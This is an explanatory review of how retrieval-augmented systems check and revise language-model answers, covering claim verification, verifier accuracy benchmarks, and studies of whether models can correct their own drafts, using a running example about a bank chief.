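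Most systems split the draft into claims, look for evidence on each one, judge whether the evidence supports it and act on the result. Suppose the draft about the bank reads, "Rao has run the bank since 2010. Its head office is in Leeds. It lends mainly to farmers."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao took over in 2010 | The passage about Rao gives 2010 | supported | keep |
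| Rao still runs the bank | The same passage says Rao left in 2015 | contradicted | rewrite |
| The head office is in Leeds | Another passage confirms the address | supported | keep |
| The bank lends mainly to farmers | None found | no evidence | delete or flag |

The repaired answer might read, "Rao ran the bank from 2010 to 2015. Its head office is in Leeds." The passages support both sentences, but the answer no longer includes who runs the bank.

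Errors can enter at every stage. The first sentence of the draft contains two claims, and a program that extracts only "Rao took over in 2010" will find support for it and never check the false half. A claim can also lose its meaning outside its context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found the statement "This is not considered overpopulation" in a collection of fact-checking tests. Nobody can tell what "this" refers to without the sentence before it. When the researchers had a language model read such statements on their own, it set aside about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

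The wording of the search also affects which evidence is found. Searching for "Rao has run the bank since 2010" may return the 2012 news story, which agrees with the draft, whereas "Who runs the bank?" doesn't assume an answer. The verifier, the program that checks the draft against the evidence, can then misjudge whether the evidence supports it. An edit can also leave behind other sentences that rely on the old claim. If the draft went on to call Rao one of the longest-serving bank chiefs in the country, correcting the dates would not remove that remark.

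The harm done by a wrong verdict depends on what the system does in response. If the system rewrites or deletes a good sentence, the reader never sees the original. Flagging the sentence leaves it in place and lets the reader decide, but this only helps readers who look into it. Withholding the whole answer avoids false statements, but long answers would rarely get through if one doubtful claim were enough to block them.

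### RARR and the smallest possible edit

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system of this kind. RARR starts only when the text is finished, so it can work on the output of any language model:

1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the draft that might need evidence.
2. For each question, the system fetches five web pages through Google and keeps the most relevant stretch of up to four sentences.
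3. The model works out which answer the draft implies and which answer the evidence implies, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft to match the evidence and changes as little else as possible.

In one example, the draft says that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR changes the figure to about two hours, based on the evidence, and leaves the rest of the draft unchanged. It also attaches a report with up to five pieces of evidence.

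A system could get perfect support by replacing the draft with a copy of some web page. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the original survived:

$$\text{preservation} = I \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x, y)}{\mathrm{length}(x)},\; 0\right)$$

Here x is the draft and y is the revision. I is 1 if a human judge finds that the revision fully keeps the draft's intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns x into y. Turning "Rao has run the bank since 2010" into "Rao ran the bank from 2010 to 2015" takes 18 changes to a text of 31 characters, so preservation is at most 1 − 18/31, or 0.42. RARR rejects edits that exceed 50 characters or half the length of the text, so it would reject this correction if the sentence stood alone, but could accept it within a longer answer.

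Human judges scored RARR on 150 texts of each type. The table also includes EFEC, an older editing model that received the same evidence.

| Text | Editor | Supported sentences, before and after | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% |
| | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% |
| | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% |
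| Replies in a conversation | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% |
| | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC increased support more than RARR did, but often by deleting sentences or condensing the whole text into one sentence. RARR kept the text intact but left more than half of the sentences unsupported, partly because it edits only when the evidence disagrees with the draft. If RARR found nothing about the bank's customers, it would leave the claim about farmers in place.

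Some of RARR's edits were wrong or incomplete. A draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* began airing on NBC in 1988. RARR found a page advertising it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the network to MeTV. In another case, RARR corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

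Gao, Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of the search query. A draft said that California produces the most peaches. When they used that sentence as the query, they found an article supporting the claim. When they used the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. The neutral question found better evidence here, but the resulting edit lowered the preservation score.

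### Chain-of-Verification without documents

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check its draft by using its own parameters to answer questions. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

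In this method, the model writes a draft, plans questions about its claims, answers those questions and writes a final version. In the better variants, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, because a model that sees its own mistake tends to repeat it. Open questions such as "Where was Clinton born?" also worked better than "Was Clinton born in New York?", since models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

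Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method with Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. For biographies, they estimated the share of correct facts using an automatic checker with access to documents.

| Version | Correct facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Checked with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Checked with the draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Draft hidden, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

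By these averages, a biography went from roughly 9.3 correct and 7.3 false facts to 8.8 correct and 3.5 false ones, so most of the facts lost were false. Lists lost a larger share of their correct answers. When the model named people with a certain profession from a certain city, the best variant cut wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The method works when a model knows a fact but fails to use it in a long answer. Only 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of separate questions about individual names. The method cannot help when the model has the fact wrong or never learned it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers. If the model learned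 about the bank from the 2012 news story, it would answer "Rao" in both the draft and the check. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding retrieval to the checking step but did not try it.

### CoV-RAG and a second search

In *Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a verification step to a retrieval-augmented system and called the result CoV-RAG. The model retrieves five passages and writes an answer. The same model then scores the passages for relevance and the answer for correctness, accurate citations, truthfulness, bias and conciseness. It also gives a true-or-false verdict and, if it judges one necessary, writes a better search query. The system uses any new query to search again and writes a new answer from the new passages.

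One of their examples shows why a new search can be necessary. A user asks who won a season of the cooking contest *The Next Iron Chef*. The retrieved text lists Elizabeth Falkner as one of the two finalists, and the model answers that she won. Editing the answer to match this text would not answer the question, because the text does not identify the winner. A more specific query might find the result.

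He et al. trained the model to verify answers using good and bad examples. Some came from an earlier model, and ChatGPT wrote others with deliberate faults, such as repeated phrases or swapped citation numbers. GPT-4 then supplied the scores, verdicts and new queries, and a check of a sample suggested that 93% of its labels were accurate.

CoV-RAG had higher average accuracy than WebGLM, an ordinary retrieval-augmented system, on four sets of factual questions. The average rose from 73.8% to 75.1% with Llama 2 13B as the underlying model, and from 71.1% to 74.8% with Vicuna 13B. Part of the gain came from CoV-RAG's training, since the model also improved when it answered only once and did not search again.

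CoV-RAG evaluates the answer as a whole, so a single wrong claim in a long answer may not change the result. In the published procedure, the second answer also replaces the first and goes to the user without being checked.

### How accurate are verifiers?

All the systems that follow need a verifier. Developers use three main kinds:

- NLI classifiers are small and fast, but their training often consists of short texts.
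- Small trained fact-checkers are language models adapted to this one task. MiniCheck 7B, for example, learned from 14,000 examples from an NLI collection and 21,000 that a much larger model had written.
- Large general models can act as judges when a prompt describes the task. They need no special training but cost more per claim.

In 2026 several companies also released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. By November they held the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) defines the measure that the leaderboard uses, balanced accuracy:

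$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right)$$

A verifier's score is the average of the share of supported claims it approves and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A verifier that approves everything scores 50%, however many of the claims are supported.

The table gives results for some of the best systems and for Qwen3-32B, a general open model from 2025. RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, and ExpertQA has questions from specialists in many fields.

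| Verifier | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (three models combined) | 79.5% | 87.8% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max (27 billion parameters) | 79.5% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
| Clef (27 billion) | 79.0% | 87.3% | 59.0% |
| nimble-v4 (9 billion) | 77.8% | 88.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 85.9% | 60.2% |

The averages are close, but the type of text makes a large difference. Hobbs and Hinson were testing their own method, GauntletScore, but they fixed its rules before the test and released its predictions for every claim.

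An average also hides which mistakes a verifier makes. Two commercial decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used as components each approved about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. Suppose an answer has twenty claims, of which sixteen are supported and four are not. At those rates, the expected result is:

| | Supported claims (16) | Unsupported claims (4) |
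|---|---|---|
| Verifier approves | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| Verifier rejects | 1.8 | 2.7 |

If the system deletes every claim the verifier rejects, the unsupported share falls from 20% to about 8%, but the answer also loses nearly two supported claims. If the verifier's errors are independent, it has about a 20% chance (0.67⁴) of catching all four unsupported claims. It would approve every claim in a fully supported twenty-claim answer only about 10% of the time (0.89²⁰), so a rule that withholds any answer with a rejected claim would block most good answers of this length.

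Combining verifiers changes the balance between rejecting supported claims and missing unsupported ones. GauntletScore judges a claim contradicted only if two models agree. Compared with its strictest component, a general-purpose model, it wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Agreement between models was more useful for deciding which claims need no further attention. The two decision models both approved 20% of the claims with high confidence, and they were right on 98.7% of those. The system still had to run its slower third model on the other 80%.

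Some of the apparent errors are faults in the tests. Seo and colleagues found that of 1,749 examples from fourteen datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to the football club Manchester United. The table shows Macro-F1 scores out of 100 before and after they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples.

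| Verifier | Original labels | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |

So scores around 80% on the original labels may understate how well verifiers do. But the corrected labels could also make the models look somewhat better than they are, since Seo and colleagues looked for faults only where at least one of four language models had disagreed with the label. MiniCheck trailed the leading model most on claims that require combining several facts. The large models improved in almost every case when the prompt included nine worked examples.

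### VerifAI: marking sentences instead of rewriting them

*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for biomedical questions that checks its draft answers without revising them. It retrieves ten abstracts from PubMed, and a small language model writes an answer with a citation after each claim. An NLI model then compares each claim with the abstract it cites. Supported sentences appear in green, contradicted ones in red and sentences without a reference in grey. When the user points at a sentence, the program shows the verdict and the closest sentence from the abstract, so a specialist can overrule a wrong verdict.

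The verifier is a DeBERTa model trained on SciFact, a set of scientific claims labelled by experts. On 122 unseen pairs of claims and abstracts from the same dataset, it was right 89% of the time, against 80% to 81% for three versions of GPT-4, which received only a short instruction and no examples. The paper's abstract says the verifier beat GPT-4 on HealthVer, another dataset, but the comparison used SciFact.

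On HealthVer, which contains claims about COVID-19 from web searches, the verifier chose the right label out of three only about half the time. That is better than chance, but it recognised just 15% of the contradictions, and 27% with more training data. A verifier can therefore look reliable on text like its training data and miss most contradictions elsewhere.

Contradictions were also the verifier's weak point on SciFact. It missed 6 of 27 and labelled four of those six as supported, often where the claim and the abstract shared many words. Another claim was that the most common side effects of the drug semaglutide affect the heart and circulation. The abstract reported that the most common ones were gastrointestinal, which rules the claim out without explicitly denying it, and the verifier answered "no evidence". The draft about Rao is difficult for a similar reason. The passage gives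 a date of departure, and the verifier has to infer from it that Rao is no longer chief executive.

### Self-MedRAG: using failed claims to search again

*Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier's verdicts to direct further searches. A DeepSeek model answers a medical question and writes an explanation. The verifier compares each statement in the explanation with every retrieved passage and counts the statement as supported if its highest entailment score exceeds 0.5. If at least 70% of the statements are supported, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the unsupported statements to the search query and tries again.

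With a 70% threshold, an explanation with twenty statements can reach the user with six unsupported. Only the highest entailment score counts, so the 2012 news story would be enough to mark "Rao runs the bank" as supported, even if another passage reported Rao's departure.

Ryan and colleagues compared a standard NLI model with Llama 3.1 8B as the verifier. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

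| System | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without a verifier | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| With the NLI model | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| With Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% | 82.9% |

The two verifiers' scores differ by about a percentage point or less. With 1,000 test questions across both datasets, that is only a handful of answers and gives little reason to prefer either verifier. The gain over the system without a verifier is larger, but the paper's figures are not quite consistent. Its chart of accuracy by round shows 83.3% on PubMedQA and 86.1% on MedQA after the second round, both higher than the final results in its table.

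Accuracy here means choosing the right option in an exam question or answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It doesn't measure how many statements in the explanations were unsupported before and after the check.

### Looking for evidence against the draft

Adding an unsupported claim to a search query may find text that repeats the claim. FVA-RAG, which Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, introduced, tries to avoid this by searching for reasons to reject the draft. A language model writes queries that could turn up refutations, retractions or expert warnings. An NLI model then estimates the probability p_j that the draft and each new passage d_j contradict each other. The system takes the highest value:

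$$s = \max_j \, p_j$$

If s is at least 0.5, the model rewrites the answer using the original passages and the new ones. For example, a draft said that a defibrillator can restart a heart that has flatlined. The second search found medical guidance that defibrillation is not recommended in that case, and the system corrected the answer.

Ravishankara tested the system with GPT-4o on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, many of which people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The system answered about 80% correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for an imitation of Self-RAG and 71% to 74% for one of Corrective RAG. The imitations of these two earlier methods prompted GPT-4o instead of using the specially trained models. GPT-4o also graded the answers.

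The test favours the method, because looking for refutations helps most when the first answer is likely to be a myth. Using the maximum could cause problems on ordinary questions, because a single passage is enough to overturn a draft. If the draft correctly said that Okafor runs the bank, the 2012 story about Rao could contradict it strongly enough to trigger a rewrite.

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to short answers. It searches with the original question, then again with the draft answer added. If the question asks for a person, place, date or number, it also searches for the draft answer alone. A model then keeps or revises the draft, and must quote evidence for any revision. A simple program rejects the revision if it is the wrong type of answer or shares too few words with that evidence.

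In one case, the question was who received the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The draft named Collin Roesler. The second round of searches found a list of winners that showed Annick Bricaud for that year, and the system changed its answer.

Huang and Deng tested the system on all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which have short, undisputed answers. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. Because the Claude version revised cautiously, it made only 8 correct answers wrong, but it also repaired only 180 and left about nine in ten of the wrong drafts wrong.

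When a revision made a correct answer wrong, it usually substituted a closely related fact. For example, when asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, the system replaced the correct date in 1920 with the date in 1958 when the place became a municipality. The program that checks revisions could not prevent this because the new date appeared in the evidence.

It is unclear whether searching with the draft answer contributed to the gain. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, the system scored 76.0% with Claude and 71.7% with GPT-5, and the scores were the same when the second round used only the original question. Simply asking the model to reconsider did about as well, scoring 74.7% with Claude and 72.0% with GPT-5. Huang and Deng did not repeat this comparison on SimpleQA, where the draft answer might matter more.

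### Missing evidence and irrelevant citations

A correct claim fails the check when the search finds no evidence for it. For 42 of 178 questions, the search in Košprdić and colleagues' system found none of the ten abstracts that experts had listed as relevant. When the system wrote from the experts' abstracts, 81% of its answers reached the same conclusion as the reference answer, compared with 71% when it used its own search results.

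The problem remains even when a system searches the whole web. Gao, Dai and colleagues found that RARR had difficulty with claims so obvious that nobody writes them down, such as "Video games require electricity". The search returned pages on related subjects rather than evidence for the claim. RARR tends to keep unsupported claims, which preserves sentences like this one but also leaves inventions in the text. A system that deleted every unsupported claim would remove both.

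Requiring a citation for every claim can hide a lack of supporting evidence. Before special training, the model in VerifAI left citations out of 18.2% of its answers. Training reduced this to 0.6%, but the model also began to add loosely related information and most often cited three abstracts per answer. In a manual review of ten questions, the models tended to cite some abstracts that gave background without answering the question. Readers can easily notice a missing citation, but they have to open an irrelevant one to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The evidence report in RARR carries a similar risk because the system selects evidence by its relevance to the questions, without testing whether it supports the revised text.

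Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer grounding checks as a service, so a company can add one without training its own verifier. These checks compare an answer with the source text they are given, so they cannot detect when that text is wrong or out of date.

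## Can a model be trusted to judge and revise its own answer?

Several of these systems use one model both to write an answer and to check it. Self-RAG's generator labels its own sentences, CoV-RAG's model scores its own answers, and in Chain-of-Verification the model answers questions about its own draft. Developers then don't need a second model, but the model may miss its own errors when it checks the answer.

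### The arguments on each side

The argument against self-checking is that the cause of an error is usually still present when the model checks its work. For example, a model that learned from old articles that Rao runs the bank may write this in its draft and then approve it. A related concern is self-preference, a tendency to rate text more highly when it resembles what the model would write. If this argument is right, a model will approve too many of its own errors, and a different model will catch more of them.

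The argument for trusting the model is that checking a sentence against a passage is easier than writing the sentence. Writing requires picking out the relevant facts from several passages and combining them, while checking only requires comparing one claim with one text. A model that left out Rao's departure while writing might still detect it when asked whether the passage supports the sentence. The passage may also contain facts that are missing from the model's parameters. If this argument is right, self-checking should help when the model has evidence to read and do little when it has none. It should also matter less which model does the checking.

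### Revision without new evidence

Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models and also compared them with people.

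Models and human annotators first answered each question. They then received it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change, but no new evidence. In one task, they chose which of four explanations fit a given answer to a maths question. In another, they guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. In a third, they answered questions about the order of events in a text. The table shows results before and after revision.

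| | Maths (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% | 1.76 → 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% | 2.01 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% | 1.79 → 1.94 |
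| Average human annotator | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |

The people improved on all three tasks, while the models stayed about the same on two and got worse at film ratings. Tao and colleagues also ran each test ten times and compared revising with answering from scratch. Revising gave significantly worse film ratings for all five models. It made no significant difference on the other two tasks, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse in maths and slightly better on the order of events. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini (from 96.8% to 96.4%) and GPT-5.2 (from 84.2% to 83.1%), also lost a little accuracy when they revised their maths answers.

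The models could sometimes find their errors. In maths, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Correcting the errors was harder. When Tao and colleagues told the models that an answer was wrong, Llama and Mistral found the right one only 17% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the other three options. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 41%. When told that an answer was right, the models almost always kept it.

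Tao and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of outside information, arguing that a second attempt cannot reduce the model's uncertainty without it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the people had no outside evidence either and still improved. On two tasks, the people's first answers were also worse than the models', which left them more room to improve. The instruction may have prompted needless changes by asking for agreement or disagreement with "another annotator". A more neutral instruction reduced the harm to film ratings but did not remove it.

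None of these tasks used retrieval, so the results are stronger evidence against methods such as Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its answer from its own parameters, than against methods that compare a sentence with a passage.

### Does a model treat its own text differently?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook an error because it appears in their own reply. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the error was that 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected it when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

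Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Language models tend to correct fewer errors in their own replies than they do when the same errors appear in a user's message. Tsui measures this difference as a "blind spot". A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models not specially trained to reason, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently correct many of these mistakes but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which seldom show a writer correcting a mistake partway through.

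A model might catch more of its own errors if it were shown its draft as if someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes something similar, a review in a new session. But this may do little for the errors that models make naturally. When Tsui took real errors from models' own answers and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the other cases the model may have lacked the information to correct the error, and then evidence would help more than a new session.

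Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking by other models. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. The checker saw the problem and a proposed solution, but no retrieved documents. They measured how much a system would gain if it drew new answers until the checker approved one:

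$$\text{gain} = \text{share of approved answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

A checker that recognises nearly every correct answer can still lose most of its benefit by letting wrong answers through. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a checker approves 54 of those but also 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 approved answers, 77% are correct, a gain of 17 percentage points over accepting every answer. If the checker approved 32 of the wrong answers instead, 63% of the approved answers would be correct, a gain of only 3 points.

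Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the answers it was judging, the more wrong answers it approved. This is consistent with self-preference, but the small gains among the strongest models may have another cause. These models often checked their work while solving the problem, and phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models. Another check of the same kind may therefore have caught few additional errors.

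The type of problem mattered too. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question. Retrieval might change this, since a model that can't name the head of the bank from memory can still check an answer against a passage saying that Rao left in 2015.

### Repair and harm when the model has evidence

Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, tested revision with retrieved evidence on 25,870 short questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Llama 3.1 8B first answered each question without documents. A retriever then found five Wikipedia passages, and the same model revised its draft after reading them. Its instructions were to keep the draft unless the evidence clearly supported a different answer.

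A larger model graded each draft and its revision separately. A *repair* is a revision that turns a wrong answer right, and a *harm* is one that turns a right answer wrong. Average accuracy reflects only the net effect of the two. A system that repairs 3% of its drafts and harms none gains three percentage points, and so does one that repairs 13% and harms 10%, but the second would benefit much more from correctly identifying which drafts to leave unchanged.

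| Retriever | Repaired | Harmed | Accuracy of drafts | Accuracy of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (vector search) | 9.3% | 3.1% | 47.4% | 53.7% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 10.6% | 3.3% | 47.4% | 54.6% |
| BM25 with a reranker | 13.4% | 3.1% | 47.4% | 57.8% |

With every retriever, revision corrected more answers than it made wrong, which supports the view that evidence makes a second attempt worthwhile. However, the percentages are shares of all questions, and revision can only make a draft wrong if it was correct to begin with. With DPR, about 474 of every 1,000 drafts were correct, and revision made 31 of them wrong, or 6.4%. It corrected 93 of the 526 wrong drafts, or 18%, so most wrong answers stayed wrong. Adding a reranker to keyword search led to more corrections but hardly reduced the number of correct drafts made wrong.

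Revision made 16.5% to 21.1% of the correct drafts wrong when none of the five retrieved passages contained an accepted answer, but only 2.2% to 2.7% when at least three did. In one case, the draft correctly gave 1947 as the year the Golden State Warriors won their first basketball championship, but the retrieved passages covered the team's seasons from 2015 to 2018, and the model changed its answer to 2015. In another, passages about *The Terminator* led the model to replace the correct screenwriter of *The Terminal*.

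The model sometimes changed a correct answer even when the retrieved passage supported it. For example, it correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife in its draft. The top passage, about the film *The Private Life of Henry VIII*, mentions the execution of "his second wife, Anne Boleyn" and later the king's marriage to Anne of Cleves. The model then changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

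The passage made this check easy, but the model was rewriting the answer and never had to judge the draft separately. Explicitly checking the sentence "Anne of Cleves was Henry VIII's second wife" against the passage might have stopped the change. Looking for the new answer in the evidence would not have been enough, because in 78% to 86% of the harmful revisions, the wrong answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages.

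### Predicting whether a revision will help

A system could avoid some harm by revising only certain drafts. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues score each revision as

$$r = z_{\text{revision}} - z_{\text{draft}}$$

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A repair therefore scores 1, a harm scores −1, and a revision that changes nothing about correctness scores 0. For a new question, the expected score is the probability of a repair minus the probability of a harm. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to estimate these probabilities from the question, the draft and the passages, before the system writes a revision. The system then revises only if the difference exceeds a threshold. They call this decision rule a policy.

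| Retriever | Always revise | Trained policy | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 53.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| BM25 | 54.6% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| BM25 with a reranker | 57.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

The policy gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over always revising, a little more than a third of what perfect choices would have gained. It made at least 94% of the possible repairs but also 38% to 46% of the possible harmful revisions. With DPR, it made about 89 of 93 possible repairs and 14 of 31 possible harmful revisions per 1,000 questions.

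The policy's judgement depended on the evidence. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained it with the passages hidden, or with passages meant for other questions, its gain over always revising fell to about 0.2 points. A policy based on asking the original model whether its draft was correct revised 85% to 93% of drafts and gained less than 0.1 points. A model trained to predict whether the draft was correct, with the passages available, gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from training and evidence, and predicting the effect of the revision added less.

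A model can judge its own answers more reliably on some kinds of questions than on others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measures how often a model's judgment ranks a right answer above a wrong one; guessing would score 0.5. Qwen-7B scored 0.886 on school science questions but only 0.667 on questions that test common misconceptions. For one of the other small models, self-checking on the science questions was less useful than the average probability of the words in its answer.

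### Answering again instead of revising

In the same study, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had the model answer from the passages without seeing its draft, as an ordinary RAG system does. They then trained a model to predict which answer would be correct, and let it choose either between the draft and a revision or between the draft and this fresh answer.

| Model and retriever | Always revise | Always answer afresh | Choose draft or revision | Choose draft or fresh answer |
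|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 53.7% | 49.1% | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 54.6% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 with a reranker | 57.8% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, DPR | 40.6% | 41.6% | 43.5% | 47.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, BM25 | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 48.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, BM25 with a reranker | 47.4% | 49.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |

Choosing between the draft and a fresh answer was better by about two points for Llama and four or more for OLMo. Llama's fresh answers were less accurate overall than its revisions, but they were a better alternative to the draft because they were right more often on the questions it got wrong. A revision often repeats the draft. Offering the revision as a third option brought no significant gain.

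Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, found something similar without retrieval, using a stronger model to revise a weaker one's answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% correctly, and this rose to 87.4% after Gemini Flash reviewed and revised the answers. But Gemini Flash got 89.9% right when it answered the questions by itself, and 90.4% when it "revised" a placeholder draft with no real content, so the improvement came from a better model answering the questions, and the draft contributed nothing. With another pair of models, revising the draft scored slightly higher than answering afresh (79.3% against 76.3%), but the content of the draft made no significant difference. Good drafts did help when the reviewer was the weaker model.

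A higher score after revision is weak evidence that a model found its mistakes, unless the researchers also had it answer again from scratch for comparison. In a retrieval-augmented system, though, nobody has checked that new answer against the retrieved passages either.

### How far the repair and harm figures apply

In *Return or Revise?*, one human annotator also graded 480 pairs of draft and revised answers without knowing which was which, and reached a clear verdict on both answers in 470 pairs. By these grades, revision repaired 8.5% of the drafts and harmed 5.7%. The net gain of 2.8 points has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.1, so this sample alone does not show that revision helps. On the TriviaQA questions, revision harmed more drafts than it repaired.

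The automatic grader counted 37 repairs and 26 harms in the same pairs, close to the annotator's 40 and 27, so lenient automatic grading does not explain why the gain was smaller in this sample than in the full test. The sample was small and weighted the three question sets equally, while more than half of the full test came from PopQA.

All the grades in this study measure whether an answer is correct, not whether a passage supports it. A revision that replaced a true but unsupported answer with another true answer from a passage would count as no change, although it would help a reader who wants to follow the citation. Also, a model wrote the drafts without documents, whereas most RAG systems write the first answer from retrieved passages, so their drafts may already contain much of what a revision could add.

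The models were small as well. The largest, GPT-OSS-20B, harmed only 1.2% to 1.6% of drafts, at most about half Llama's rate. CounterRefine also spoiled very few correct answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it blocks some revisions automatically, so the result can't be credited to the stronger model alone. Still, both results suggest that better systems can harm fewer than 3% of drafts.

Since one model both drafted and revised in every test, *Return or Revise?* cannot show whether a different reviser would have done less harm.

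### Comparing self-checking with a separate checker

In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly on answers written from retrieved passages. In their system, Llama 3 8B writes an answer with citations, and a verifier removes statements that the cited passages do not support. The model also writes a short answer from each useful passage. These short answers go through the same check, and the model combines everything that passed into a final answer. Qian and colleagues ran the system with three verifiers on 200 questions from ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions also used to test Self-RAG.

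| Verifier | Expected answers included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, checking itself | 35.8% | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| NLI model | 36.9% | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.0% | 82.8% | 75.9% |

Both separate verifiers led to better citations than self-checking, but correctness barely changed. The citation scores follow the method of Gao and colleagues, which uses an NLI model as the judge, so they may be biased towards the NLI verifier. This bias would not explain why DeepSeek-R1 also did better than Llama.

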